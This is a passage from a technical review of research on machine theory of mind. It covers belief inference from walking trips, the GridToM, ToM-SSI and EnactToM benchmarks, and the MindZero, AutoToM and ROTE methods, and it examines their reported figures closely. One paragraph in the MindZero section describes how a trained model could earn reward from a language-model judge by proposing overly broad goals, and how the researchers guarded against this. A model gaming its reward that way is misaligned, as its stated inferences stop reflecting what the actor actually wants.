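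The low F1 score may partly reflect how little evidence five recent trips contain. Suppose an actor normally visits a café on one trip in eight, three times the average for a place. If the actor believes it is open, the chance that it doesn't appear in five trips is (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. If the actor believes it is closed, the chance is 100%. An absence only about doubles the odds that the actor believes the café is closed, which raises the probability from the overall rate of 13.5% to about 23%. Closures come in patterns, so a good observer could do better by considering several places at once. A Bayesian model with a variable for beliefs, like the one in the food-truck study, would show how much better, but the researchers didn't include one.

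Another experiment used actors with more false beliefs, so that about 30% of beliefs were "closed", and the F1 score rose to about 52%. Part of that rise comes from "closed" beliefs being more common, since marking every place as closed would score 24% in the original setting and 46% in this one.

### From simulated to recorded walks

Beliefs are easier to infer in the simulator than from recordings of real people, because a simulated actor's tastes never change. If the actor stops visiting a favourite café, the cause is either chance or a false belief. A real person may have found a better café, changed jobs or learned correctly that the old one has closed. *Evidence for a Conserved Quantity in Human Mobility* (2016) found that the number of places people visit regularly stays at about 25, while the places gradually change. An observer trained on these simulated actors could mistake an ordinary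 change of habit for a false belief.

Real routes also differ from simulated ones. *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities* (Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed more than 550,000 walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. People strayed further from the shortest route on longer trips, and often took a different route back. A model in which people prefer streets that point towards their destination fitted these walks better than one in which they try to take the shortest route but misjudge distances. The simulator ranks routes by length, so an observer trained on it could misread a normal detour. The Bayesian model's 94.2% also depends on knowing how the simulated actors move.

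The lack of training labels is a bigger obstacle. The same walks can fit many combinations of beliefs and desires, so Doering and colleagues could train and check the belief estimates only because the simulator recorded what each actor believed. Ordinary location records lack such labels, as Doering and colleagues say of real-world datasets in general, but some recordings of behaviour have them. *BOSS* (2022), for example, is a video dataset of people interacting, with labels for what they believe.

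Experimenters can also control what people know. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) used 75 recordings of people on a rescue mission in Minecraft. Only some players were told that a beep meant a victim was nearby. A network trained with labels for ten concepts, including what each player had been told, predicted the next room or victim with 84.0% accuracy. Without the labels for players' knowledge, it scored 69.2%, and a standard network with no concept labels scored 73.0%. Knowledge labels may therefore help more when missing information affects much of what people do, although the test set had only about 15 recordings.

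For location records, Doering and colleagues suggest using disruptions announced at a known time. If some travellers change their route only after a station closure is announced, the timing roughly indicates who knew. Those who still walk to the station presumably believe it is open. The simulator never produces that kind of false belief, so the network would have to learn it from new data.

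## GridToM and ToM-SSI: belief questions for large pretrained models

Doering and colleagues had to train their network on labelled trips before they could test it. Researchers can test a large pretrained model without this step by describing an episode in words, pictures, or both, and asking what an actor believes. They can put the same questions to many models this way, but unlike in the earlier tests, they don't control what the models saw in training. Companies publish little about their training data, so outsiders can't check which stories and answers are new to a model.

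### Turning an episode into a question

Most early tests of theory of mind in language models were short written stories modeled on the Sally-Anne test. Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*, argued that such stories may have appeared in the models' training data, and that the wording can reveal the answer. They proposed generating new episodes in a grid world instead, and ran a pilot study.

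Their prompts give the size of the map, the position and colour of each object, and what the actor can do and see, followed by a map drawn in letters, a numbered list of moves and a multiple-choice question. In one sample, the actor stands next to a grey key, with a red box farther to the right. It turns away from the key, walks two cells to the right and turns to face the box. The model must choose the next move from "left", "right" and "forward". The answer is "forward", because an actor that wanted the key would have taken it at the start.

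The pilot tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on nine mental-state tasks and a "reality check", with 100 questions per task. GPT-4 did best at naming the subgoal an actor was pursuing, with 91% correct, or 96% after seeing one worked example. That task is easier than it sounds because the subgoals always come in the same order (key, door, object), so the model only has to check which ones the actor has completed. Both models were weaker on preferences, limited sight, missing knowledge and second-order beliefs.

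The reality check asked which of two objects was closer to the actor after its last move. The prompt gave the actor's position after every step, but GPT-4 still got only 83% right, or 95% when given an example. Some wrong answers about beliefs may therefore come from mistakes about where the actor and objects are.

### GridToM: the same story with the door open or closed

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with matching text. Each map is 10 × 7 cells and has three coloured rooms and two actors. In a typical episode, the white actor enters the red room while the yellow actor watches from the corridor. Yellow then goes into the green room, and while yellow is there, white moves from the red room to the purple one.

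Each episode comes in two versions that differ in one detail. In the true-belief version, yellow leaves the green door open and sees white move, while in the false-belief version, yellow closes the door and doesn't see the move. The first-order question asks which room yellow believes white is in, and the right answer is purple in one version and red in the other. Combining 27 maps, two starting positions, two orientations and six orders of movement gives 648 pairs. Li and colleagues tested models on 500 of them.

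The models received seven frames from each video, a text account of the events, or the two together. The table shows the percentage of first-order questions they answered correctly in 2025. "Both" is the percentage of pairs in which the model got both versions right.

| Input | Answered by | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video and text | Humans | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
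| Video and text | GPT-4o | 6.2 | 100.0 | 6.2 |
| Video and text | Doubao-1.5-vision-pro | 16.8 | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Video and text | DeepSeek-VL2-small | 68.4 | 43.8 | 13.4 |
| Video and text | Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 | 97.0 | 23.6 |
| Video and text | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 53.2 | 42.8 | 0.8 |
| Video only | Humans | 84.6 | 99.8 | 84.6 |
| Video only | GPT-4o | 69.6 | 30.4 | 5.6 |
| Video only | Qwen2-VL-7B | 52.2 | 48.6 | 5.2 |
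| Text only | Humans | 98.0 | 98.1 | 96.6 |
| Text only | Doubao-1.5-pro | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Text only | DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |
| Text only | GPT-4o | 14.2 | 100.0 | 14.2 |
| Text only | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o and Llama would have scored perfectly on a test with only false beliefs. Llama always named the room where yellow had last seen white from the corridor, whether or not yellow had watched white leave it. Rabinowitz and colleagues had avoided this problem in ToMnet's test by including swaps that the actor could see.

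The "both" column also helps to explain scores near 50%. The right answers differ within a pair, so a model that names the same room twice gets exactly one of them right. The percentage of such pairs is

true belief + false belief − 2 × both

For GPT-4o on video alone, this is 69.6 + 30.4 − 11.2, or about 89%. Qwen2-VL's figure is about 90%. These models usually gave the same answer whether the door was open or closed, so they weren't guessing at random, but the one detail that mattered hardly affected them. Some of their errors may come from misreading the pictures. When asked simple questions about what happened, such as which room the white actor entered first, GPT-4o was right 75.9% of the time and people 99.9%.

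Li and colleagues think that the models rely too much on patterns from false-belief stories. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar, older case, a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the person would expect chocolate, but often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. The review attributes many such errors to limited knowledge of the world, because a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag. That explanation doesn't work for GridToM's text version, where Llama gave the standard false-belief answer even though the text states that yellow "can see everything happening outside the green room".

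Doubao-1.5-pro's perfect score on text shows that this wasn't a limit of language models in general, even in 2025.

In the second-order questions, the white agent glimpses the yellow agent's door while leaving the red room. The model has to work out where white thinks yellow believes white to be. Sometimes yellow opens or closes the door at that moment, so white is wrong about what yellow saw. Given video and text, no model got more than about 17% of pairs right, while people got 99.8%. Given text alone, the best model was Doubao-1.5-pro, with 50.9%. The paper prints the answers to its two true-belief samples the wrong way round, although the human scores suggest the test itself used the right ones.

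### Finding and changing the attention heads

A model that answers wrongly may still have information about who saw what, because that information may exist inside the network without reaching the output. Li and colleagues looked for it in LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL. Both are transformers, which compute attention in many separate units called heads. The researchers recorded each head's output at the end of the input and trained a linear probe on it to tell correct examples from incorrect ones, so guessing would score 50%. The probes were accurate for many heads in the middle and later layers, but not for those in the early layers.

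For the true-belief episodes, the researchers made correct and incorrect examples by pairing a video with a right or a wrong statement of the actor's belief. For the first-order false-belief episodes, the correct examples used the actor's own view, with everything behind the closed door masked, and the incorrect ones used the full map. A head could separate these false-belief examples by detecting only whether part of the picture was missing, without representing a belief.

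The next experiment changed the heads' activity while the model answered. For each of the most accurate heads, the researchers replaced its output with

output + α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction that the probe had learned, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α sets the strength of the push. The rest of the network stayed as it was. The table shows first-order accuracy in percent before and after the change.

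| Model and input | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video and text | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL, video and text | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, video only | 50.8 → 54.4 | 48.2 → 51.2 | 0.4 → 16.4 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 52.2 → 53.8 | 48.6 → 52.2 | 5.2 → 18.6 |

LLaVA's rise from 0.8% to 22.0% in the last column still leaves it below the 25% expected from random guessing on both versions. LLaVA had been naming the same room in nearly every pair, so any disturbance that made its two answers less alike would raise this score towards 25%, whether or not the model took account of the door. The video-only results fit this explanation, since accuracy on the separate versions hardly moved from 50%. The evidence that LLaVA took account of the door is stronger with video and text, because it also improved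 on each version separately.

Qwen2-VL's figures can't all come from the same run. A model that is right on 60.4% of true-belief questions and 97.4% of false-belief ones must get both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2%. Perhaps the researchers chose the best push strength separately for each column, which would exaggerate the gains. Pushing the heads towards the full-map view helped less than pushing them towards the actor's view, so the direction seems to matter. A comparison with random pushes of the same size would show how much it matters.

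Probes had given similar results on written stories. In a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), probes on the attention heads of two small language models could read out a character's belief separately from the true state of the world. But heads that distinguish the two needn't be specialised for beliefs. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) traced how Qwen2.5-14B answers false-belief questions. They found a group of heads in the middle layers that responds whenever a representation no longer matches the world, whether it is a belief or a photograph. A second group, in later layers, then retrieves the answer. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to beliefs.

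The heads in GridToM could be of this general kind. If so, the experiment didn't locate a representation of other minds as such, though the heads could still be useful for theory of mind, since noticing a mismatch is part of the task.

Model size may matter too. GridToM probed two small models, with about seven billion weights each. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 openly available language models, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character would know.

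### ToM-SSI: who heard what

GridToM's actors only walk and watch. In ToM-SSI, introduced by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling (2025), three or four actors also exchange information. As in SymmToM, actors normally try to learn and share what they can, know what information the others started with, and hear only those in the cells around them. ToM-SSI has four pieces of information, and the model answers questions as an outside observer.

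Each scene comes with three questions:

- The percept question asks whether one actor could hear another.
- The belief question asks what an actor thinks it or someone else knows, or has just been told.
- The intention question asks whom an actor will approach next, or what it will say.

A sample scene with four designers shows how the answers depend on each other. Designer A2 knows the colour scheme and the design concept. A1, in the next cell, announces the client feedback. The value of approaching someone is the number of pieces of information A2 could learn from them plus the number it could share.

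| Designer | What they know | Value if A2 heard A1 | Value if A2 did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Font, concept | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A1 | Feedback, concept | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A3 | Feedback, colours, font | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

A2 heard the announcement, so it should go to A0. A model that wrongly places A2 out of earshot will predict that it goes to A3. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore count a scene as solved only when all three answers are right. In this task, guessing would get all three right about 4% of the time.

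The other four tasks vary what the actors know and want. In one, an actor sees two others talking but is too far away to hear them. In another, an actor doesn't know which of two missing pieces of information someone has just learned. In the third, an actor wants nobody to learn anything, so it should repeat what everyone already knows. In the last, an actor wants to inform one colleague while keeping a rival ignorant.

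Fifteen models were tested on the 6,000 questions. Twenty people answered 45 questions each and saw only the picture version. The table gives the percentage of scenes for which all three answers were right, as reported in September 2025.

| Task | Humans | o4-mini, pictures | GPT-4o, pictures | GPT-4o, text | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing one message | 85.0 | 8.8 | 9.5 | 39.8 | 42.5 |
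| Watching others talk | 78.3 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Uncertain message | 83.3 | 32.8 | 25.8 | 58.5 | 61.8 |
| Obstructive actor | 81.7 | 25.5 | 22.2 | 45.8 | 61.3 |
| Helping one, blocking another | 73.3 | 25.5 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 71.8 |
| Average | 80.3 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 41.4 | 50.1 |

The best model when given pictures, o4-mini, solved about a quarter as many scenes as people did. Most of that gap comes from the percept questions, which are the simplest. Each has two possible answers, yet o4-mini got only 15% to 34% of them right.

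A score that far below 50% means that a model is consistently wrong. Going by the task descriptions, the actors in the percept questions can always hear each other. A model that always assumed they were too far apart would therefore score 0%, and one that always assumed they were close enough would score 100% without looking at the map. The percept score, high or low, is a poor measure of whether a model reads the map. But GPT-4o's written reasoning does show that it misread the pictures. It often set up a coordinate system, changed it from scene to scene, and put actors in the wrong cells. It did better when it described positions relative to each other, such as one actor being to the right of another.

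The belief questions have the opposite weakness, because some need hardly any inference. In the task with a rival, the model must name the piece of information the rival lacks, but the prompt already lists what everyone knows. GPT-4o scored 100% on this question when given pictures, but 0% on both the percept and the intention questions for the same scenes.

Watching two others talk was the hardest task. Suppose one actor lacks the photograph, the other lacks the press release, and each gives the other the missing information. An onlooker out of earshot should conclude that both now know everything, since they wanted to help and each knew what the other lacked. Bortoletto and colleagues read through Llama 3.2 11B's answers. Most of its errors ignored that actors know what the others started with, and treated an actor who hadn't mentioned a piece of information as still lacking it. When it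 got the percept and belief right but the intention wrong, it had usually recalled the onlooker's knowledge incorrectly. With a rival present, its answers sometimes didn't account for a colleague being able to pass a secret on.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores probably have little to do with reasoning. It solved at most about 1% of the scenes in any task, and on text it answered under 8% of the belief questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. Many of its answers were probably in the wrong format or incomplete.

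### Stating a belief and acting on it

GridToM and ToM-SSI only require a model to answer questions. In *EnactToM*, published in May 2026, Juneja, Lu and colleagues call the ability to do this literal theory of mind, and contrast it with functional theory of mind, which means choosing actions that take account of what others know. Their benchmark measures both on the same tasks. It consists of 300 household tasks in a 3D simulator, nearly all with two or three agents that a language model controls. Each agent is barred from some rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages.

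In one task, the team has to put a picture frame on the right cabinet, and each agent can send only one message. Agent 0 knows which cabinet is right, but the cabinet is in the kitchen, which agent 0 can't enter. It spends the first part of the episode on other jobs. Agent 1 doesn't know which cabinet is right, guesses, and sends agent 2 to the wrong one with the frame. Agent 0 names the right cabinet on turn 16, when the episode is nearly over and agent 2 has no messages left.

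At the end of an episode, each agent answers questions about what a teammate would report, such as whether a cabinet is open. These answers determine the literal score. The functional score depends only on whether the objects ended up as the task required.

The benchmark has a standard and a hard split. On the hard split, none of the seven models completed any task on all three attempts, while they averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. The models included GPT-5.4, o3 and two versions of Gemini. The two results are not directly comparable because 45.0% is an average over single attempts, so the table uses the same measure for both, averaged over the seven models.

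| Measure | Acting, standard | Answering, standard | Acting, hard | Answering, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over single attempts (%) | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |
| Right on all three attempts (%) | 5.7 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 16.4 |

The gap on the hard split is still large on either measure. The 0.0% figure adds little to the 5.2% above it, because a model that succeeds on 5.2% of attempts would complete a given task three times in a row only about once in 7,000 sets of three, if the attempts are independent. The percentages imply that the researchers scored 40 tasks per split.

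On the standard split there is no gap at all. Gemini-Flash even did better at acting (42.5%) than at answering (27.5%).

How the hard split was built helps explain this difference. A coding agent wrote new tasks after seeing examples, 90% of which current models had failed, compared with 80% for the standard split. According to an appendix, the benchmark normally accepts a task only if a model fails it with partial information and succeeds when every agent knows everything. Selecting tasks that models fail lowers the functional score, and nothing similar lowers the literal score. The hard split therefore shows that models answer much better than they act on some tasks, but not how common such tasks are.

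The belief questions also come after the episode ends, so an agent may answer correctly about what its teammate knows even if it learned this too late to use it. Asking the same questions just before each important decision would be a fairer comparison.

Juneja and colleagues reviewed 40 failed episodes by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns in coordinating who knows what. In eight of the 40, an agent did its job but never made sure the teammate who needed to know was informed. In their example, an agent opens a fridge and doesn't tell anyone. But under the benchmark's rules, an open fridge counts whether or not anyone knows about it, so silence alone wouldn't make the task fail. Other cases are clearer, such as an agent that twice tries to message a teammate it can't reach and never sends the crucial fact to the one it can.

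Some of these failures may be due more to planning than to beliefs. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built from failures of language-model teams, notes that such failures can also come from the communication protocol, tool use or system design. It adds that capable models sometimes coordinate poorly even when they lose nothing by helping.

Other studies have found similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) looks for them in written stories, including some that leave out words such as "sees" and "believes". In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) placed two agents in cooperative and competitive scenes where they could speak, move, look at things and show facial expressions. They tested 13 models, 11 of them vision-language models, with 200 trials each. The vision-language models were assigned a depth of reasoning about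 beliefs but didn't behave as it required, and changing that depth made no reliable difference. A system with a separate theory-of-mind module succeeded in every condition.

The last result needs the same caution as HBToM's success on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, because the designers built in the link between belief and action that the test measures. Yan and colleagues also found that most models couldn't produce coherent signals with their gaze or movement. A model with that problem will fail regardless of what it has inferred about its partner.

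All of these are general-purpose models that were not trained specifically to infer goals, and stronger ones have appeared since. GridToM and ToM-SSI tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the seven models in EnactToM were available by May 2026. The programs that newer models wrote for Yōkai suggest that models have quickly become better at choosing actions. However, those models could test their programs before playing, while an agent in EnactToM has to decide whom to tell during the episode, often while limited to one message.

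## MindZero: learning to infer goals without labels

The models in GridToM and ToM-SSI answered belief questions without training on the task. Training might help, but it usually requires examples with correct answers, and recordings of people rarely include what each person wanted. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small pretrained models from behaviour alone. The model proposes goals that might explain what an actor has done so far. A planner calculates how likely those actions would be under each goal, and the result becomes the model's training reward. After training, the model answers in one pass without the planner.

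### The Construction grid world

Construction is a 10 × 10 map with up to 20 obstacles and eight objects of different colours. The actor wants to put two of the objects next to each other, so it picks one up and carries it to the other. The observer sees the whole map and every move, and must infer which of the 28 possible pairs the actor wants to bring together.

The simulated actor takes shortest paths and always fetches the object nearer to its starting point first. If it picks up the blue block first, an observer that knows this habit can infer from that one action that the actor's other object must be farther from the start than the blue block was.

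### From explanations to rewards

The model receives a picture of the map with the actor's path drawn on it. When its task is to help the actor, it answers with two candidate pairs and a probability for each. The reward is

R = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to goal i. The planner supplies P(actions | goalᵢ). The bracketed part is high when the model favours goals that explain the actions well. The last part is the entropy of the answer, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly, and it discourages the model from committing too early. In the grid world the prior, P(goalᵢ), is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on which answer is best.

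For a given list of goals, this reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the ones Bayes' rule would give. In the corridor example, a first step to the left had a probability of 0.88 under goal A and 0.12 under goal B. Without the constant prior, the reward is 0 for a model that assigns 88% to A and 12% to B, −0.13 for one that assigns 100% to A, and −0.43 for one that assigns 50% to each.

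The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 32 answers to each prompt from the model and then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Training needs no goal labels, but someone must supply a planner that encodes the map, the rules and the actor's way of planning. In a world this small, the planner could also rank all 28 pairs, and the top-ranked pair could serve as a label. The reward therefore carries much the same information as labels would, provided that the planner models the actor correctly.

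### Questions about the actor's goal

Zhang, Lu and colleagues first trained the model on 2,400 two-choice questions about 800 episodes. In some questions, the episode stops before the actor has picked anything up, and the model has to predict, for example, which block the actor will take. In others, the episode stops later, and the model has to predict where the actor will put the block it is carrying. They tested the model on 300 questions about 100 new episodes.

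The main comparison was with *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which runs inverse planning from scratch for every question and uses a language model to estimate the probabilities. The table gives accuracy and, for models whose size is public, the computation per question in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Observer | Accuracy (%) | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, no extra training | 37.7 | 3.6 |
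| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 43.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | – |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 83.7 | – |
| AutoToM with Qwen3-VL-4B | 49.3 | 344.4 |
| AutoToM with GPT-5.2 | 57.3 | – |
| MindZero, from Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.0 | 3.6 |
| MindZero, from Qwen3-VL-8B | 92.3 | 7.2 |

MindZero was the most accurate and used about a hundredth of the computation that AutoToM needed with the same small model. These figures exclude the computation used for MindZero's one-time training. AutoToM requires no training.

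Guessing would score 50%, so the 4B model scored well below chance before training. It may have followed a misleading cue or given unusable answers. Some of MindZero's gain could therefore come from learning to read the picture or to answer in the right form. Gemini-3-Pro reached 83.7% without training on the task, and stronger general models have come out since.

AutoToM can't take pictures as input, so the researchers gave it the coordinates of every object as text, which should have made the task easier. But when its language model produced output that the program couldn't read, they counted it as an even split between the answers. This rule pulls scores towards 50%, so AutoToM's results with small models may partly reflect formatting errors.

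The table shows that a trained network can beat AutoToM, which relies on a language model's guesses about how likely each move is. MindZero's reward, by contrast, came from exact calculations. The table doesn't include ordinary inverse planning with the right planner, which might score even higher, so it's unclear how close MindZero comes to that method.

### Helping before the actor has finished

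In the assistance task, a second agent watches the actor and tries to help. At each step, MindZero updates its two candidate goals, and the helper chooses the move with the best expected result across both. It assumes that the actor will go for the nearer object, so it goes for the other one. Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured the help as

speedup = (time the actor needs alone) / (time it needs with help) − 1

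MindZero was trained on 1,000 unlabelled episodes for this task. On 20 test episodes, each run three times, the 8B version achieved a speedup of 24.5%. At that speedup, a job that takes 100 steps alone would take about 80. The table also includes a household version of the task, with separately trained models.

| Source of the goal estimates | Grid-world speedup (%) | Household speedup (%) |
|---|---|---|
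| Best small model before training | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 with 235 billion weights | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| Best version of MindZero | 24.5 | 19.1 |

In the grid world, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash changed their predictions so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up. MindZero's predictions became steadily more accurate as the actor moved.

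However, MindZero also had better instructions. Its prompt included the rule that the actor always fetches the nearer object first and an instruction to list each pair in that order. The other models' prompts included neither. Gemini-3-Flash nearly matched MindZero in the household results, which suggests that the large models' scores of zero in the grid world don't reflect a general inability to infer goals.

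### What was new at test time

The grid-world test maps came from the same generator as the training maps, with the same size, number of objects and kind of goal. The actor followed the same rules, except that it took a random action 15% of the time during evaluation. The results are therefore good evidence that MindZero can handle new layouts and a somewhat erratic actor. Zhang, Lu and colleagues report no tests with larger maps, goals involving three blocks, or actors that plan differently.

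The household experiments don't test transfer from the grid world either. Their models were trained on household episodes, starting from different base models that read text instead of pictures. The experiments also used a large language model instead of the planner to estimate how likely each action was.

For household assistance, the researchers trained on 20 episodes and tested on 16. They describe the test apartments as different from the training apartments, but their appendix lists one of the two test apartments among the five used for training. The training and test episodes cover the same four jobs, such as setting a table or loading a dishwasher.

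On a separate set of household questions, the best version of MindZero scored 77.8%. AutoToM scored 80.2% with Gemini-3-Flash and 67.5% with the large model that had evaluated MindZero's answers during training. So a small model can learn to answer these questions better than inverse planning does when it uses the large model that evaluated the small one. However, MindZero had trained on thousands of questions built to resemble the test, while AutoToM had no training.

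### Running inverse planning anew each time

Because it has no training phase, AutoToM has to work out which mental states matter in each new problem. It starts with the simplest model of the actor that could answer the question. A language model suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as the actor's goal, and estimates how likely each one makes the observed actions. The program then applies Bayes' rule and gives the result a score:

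U = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden mental variables)

If the score is below −0.693, AutoToM adds another variable or looks further back in time. A fair coin toss would score −0.693 before any penalty for variables, so the threshold is easy to meet. With two hidden variables and two possible answers, AutoToM stops once it assigns one answer a probability of about 64%.

In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses without her knowledge. The initial model covers what she saw and believes, and gives even odds on whether she thinks the roses are fresh. AutoToM then adds her goal and actions. She is using the roses for an anniversary bouquet, so she probably believes they are fresh.

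Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested how well this generalises by running the same program, AutoToM, on five question sets with different kinds of stories, mental states and numbers of people. With GPT-4o it averaged 82.4%, against 63.4% for GPT-4o answering directly. When they forced it to use one standard model of an actor throughout, the average fell to 72.6%, and the score on questions about several people interacting fell from 81.4% to 50.8%. Choosing the variables afresh for each problem therefore accounts for about half of AutoToM's average advantage over GPT-4o alone.

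AutoToM also did well on the older grid-world studies by Baker and colleagues, where its estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.73 to 0.93, so its weak results in Construction don't show that it fails on every map.

AutoToM uses about 27 calls to the language model and 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. Zhang, Lu and colleagues left it out of their assistance tests because it was too slow for real-time use. In its own household assistance experiment, AutoToM had achieved a speedup of 27.7%, more than any version of MindZero did in its tests. But these results come from separate experiments, and a speedup measured in simulator steps doesn't include the time a helper spends computing between steps.

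### Describing an actor with a short program

A person patrolling a building may follow a fixed route, and an observer can predict the next turn without inferring what the person wants. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a method called ROTE on this idea in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. A language model writes up to 30 short Python programs that might produce an actor's observed behaviour. Each program assigns most of the probability to the action it predicts and divides the small remainder among the other actions. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to programs that match the actor's past moves.

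The ROTE test in Construction used ten hand-written actors. Some follow simple rules, such as "go left until you hit a wall, then go right". Others plan routes to blocks and carry the blocks somewhere. The observer watched 20 steps and predicted the next ten. The table gives each method's percentage of correct predictions with the best of three small language models. Guessing at random among the six actions would score about 17%.

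| Method | Scripted actors | People acting out the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52.2 | 32.9 |
| Language model predicting directly | 34.0 | 17.6 |
| AutoToM | 20.2 | 15.6 |

AutoToM is at a disadvantage here because a patrol has no destination to infer. It also scored exactly zero with two of the three language models, so unusable output was probably at least part of its problem. ROTE has an advantage because the actors really were short programs, and even the human players followed the same ten scripts.

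In the generalisation test, ROTE watched an actor for 20 steps in one map and then predicted its next ten moves in another, without updating the programs and weights from the first map. Its accuracy fell but stayed significantly higher than that of every other method, including a ToMnet-style network trained by behaviour cloning. Jha and colleagues show these results only in a chart, without exact figures. The actors followed the same ten scripts the network had trained on, but this familiarity wasn't enough for it to match ROTE. A rule like "turn when you reach a wall" applies to any map with walls, which probably explains much of ROTE's success.

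ROTE also did best in a household simulator whose actors were language models pursuing goals. It correctly predicted which of 19 tools an actor would use next in 53.7% of cases, compared with 33.3% for a language model predicting directly. Requiring the programs to have a strict structure of states and transitions lowered ROTE's accuracy there.

ROTE predicts actions without having to name a goal, so these scores don't measure whether it can infer which two blocks belong together, as MindZero must. A helper could run a good program forward to see where the actor will end up. But one of the sample programs for Construction picks a random free direction, and one of ROTE's written summaries describes a patrolling actor as exploring at random. Programs like these may predict some moves correctly but would be little use to a helper.

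### When the planner is wrong about the actor

MindZero's reward depends on the planner's assumptions, so if one is wrong, training can reward the wrong goal. Suppose an actor wants to join the red and blue blocks, and red is closer. Unlike the simulated actor, it prefers to fetch the farther block first, so it passes red and picks up blue. The planner assumes that actors fetch the closer block first, so it gives these moves a low probability under the goal "red and blue". If yellow is farther away than blue, the same moves fit "blue and yellow" very well. Training would then reward the model for naming blue and yellow, and more episodes with such actors would make the error more consistent. The actor would contradict that answer when it walked back to red, but by then little of the task would be left to help with.

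How much damage this does depends on how strict the planner is. The simulated actor chooses actions with the equivalent of β = 100, so it almost never strays from the best route except through the random actions added for evaluation. If the scoring planner were equally strict, a single detour would count as nearly conclusive evidence against the true goal, whereas a lower β would give that detour less weight.

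The grid-world experiments can't reveal this problem because the actor has the habit that the prompt describes. The 15% of actions that are random don't reveal it either, because they favour no particular wrong goal. Their effects tend to cancel out over an episode, whereas a consistent habit keeps biasing the inference in the same direction.

Using a language model as the judge avoids a fixed planning rule but gives the trained model another way to earn reward for a bad explanation. In the household task, a goal that includes every object in the kitchen makes almost any action look likely. To counter this, Zhang, Lu and colleagues added a prior that gives implausible goals a low score. Without the prior, the speedup fell only from 19.1% to 17.0%. Allowing one candidate goal lowered it to 10.3%, and removing the entropy term lowered it to 5.2%, so committing to a goal too early was the more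 serious problem in this experiment.

Twelve students also carried out four household tasks, with help based on different models' goal estimates. MindZero gave a speedup of 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model before training and 23.4% for Gemini-3-Flash. This is encouraging, since real people don't follow the simulated actor's rules. The difference from Gemini-3-Flash wasn't statistically significant, but the reported standard errors match a calculation over only four task averages, too few to show that the two models are equally good. The household version's reward came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how the grid-world version would perform with real people.

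One remedy is to infer how an actor plans as well as what it wants. HBToM did this in a limited way by estimating each actor's efficiency, and *Smart Help* (2024) trains a household helper to estimate a person's goals and capabilities together. Neither efficiency nor capability covers a preference for fetching the farther block first, so someone would have to add that preference to the model. An inverse planner that runs at test time could use the corrected planner immediately, while MindZero would need retraining because its weights were learned with the old one. ROTE could in principle write the habit into a program without anyone listing it beforehand. But when people acted out the scripts, human observers predicted goal-directed behaviour, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, better than ROTE did.

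## Why learned intent inference breaks in new scenes

Learned observers may misjudge goals or beliefs in new scenes for at least four reasons. The training scenes may have favoured a shortcut. An actor's behaviour may fit several goals equally well, however much of it the observer sees. The observer may lose track of who moved what. Or the training method may teach a model the answers but not how to work them out. All four explanations can be true at once, but they predict different errors.

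### Shortcuts that training barely penalises

Suppose an actor always walks to the object it prefers, and in 90% of the training scenes this is also the nearest object. An observer that has learned "actors go to the nearest object" is right in 90% of those scenes. It also scores about 90% on new maps from the same generator, so an ordinary held-out test doesn't reveal the error. It scores 0% on a test with only scenes where the preferred object is not the nearest.

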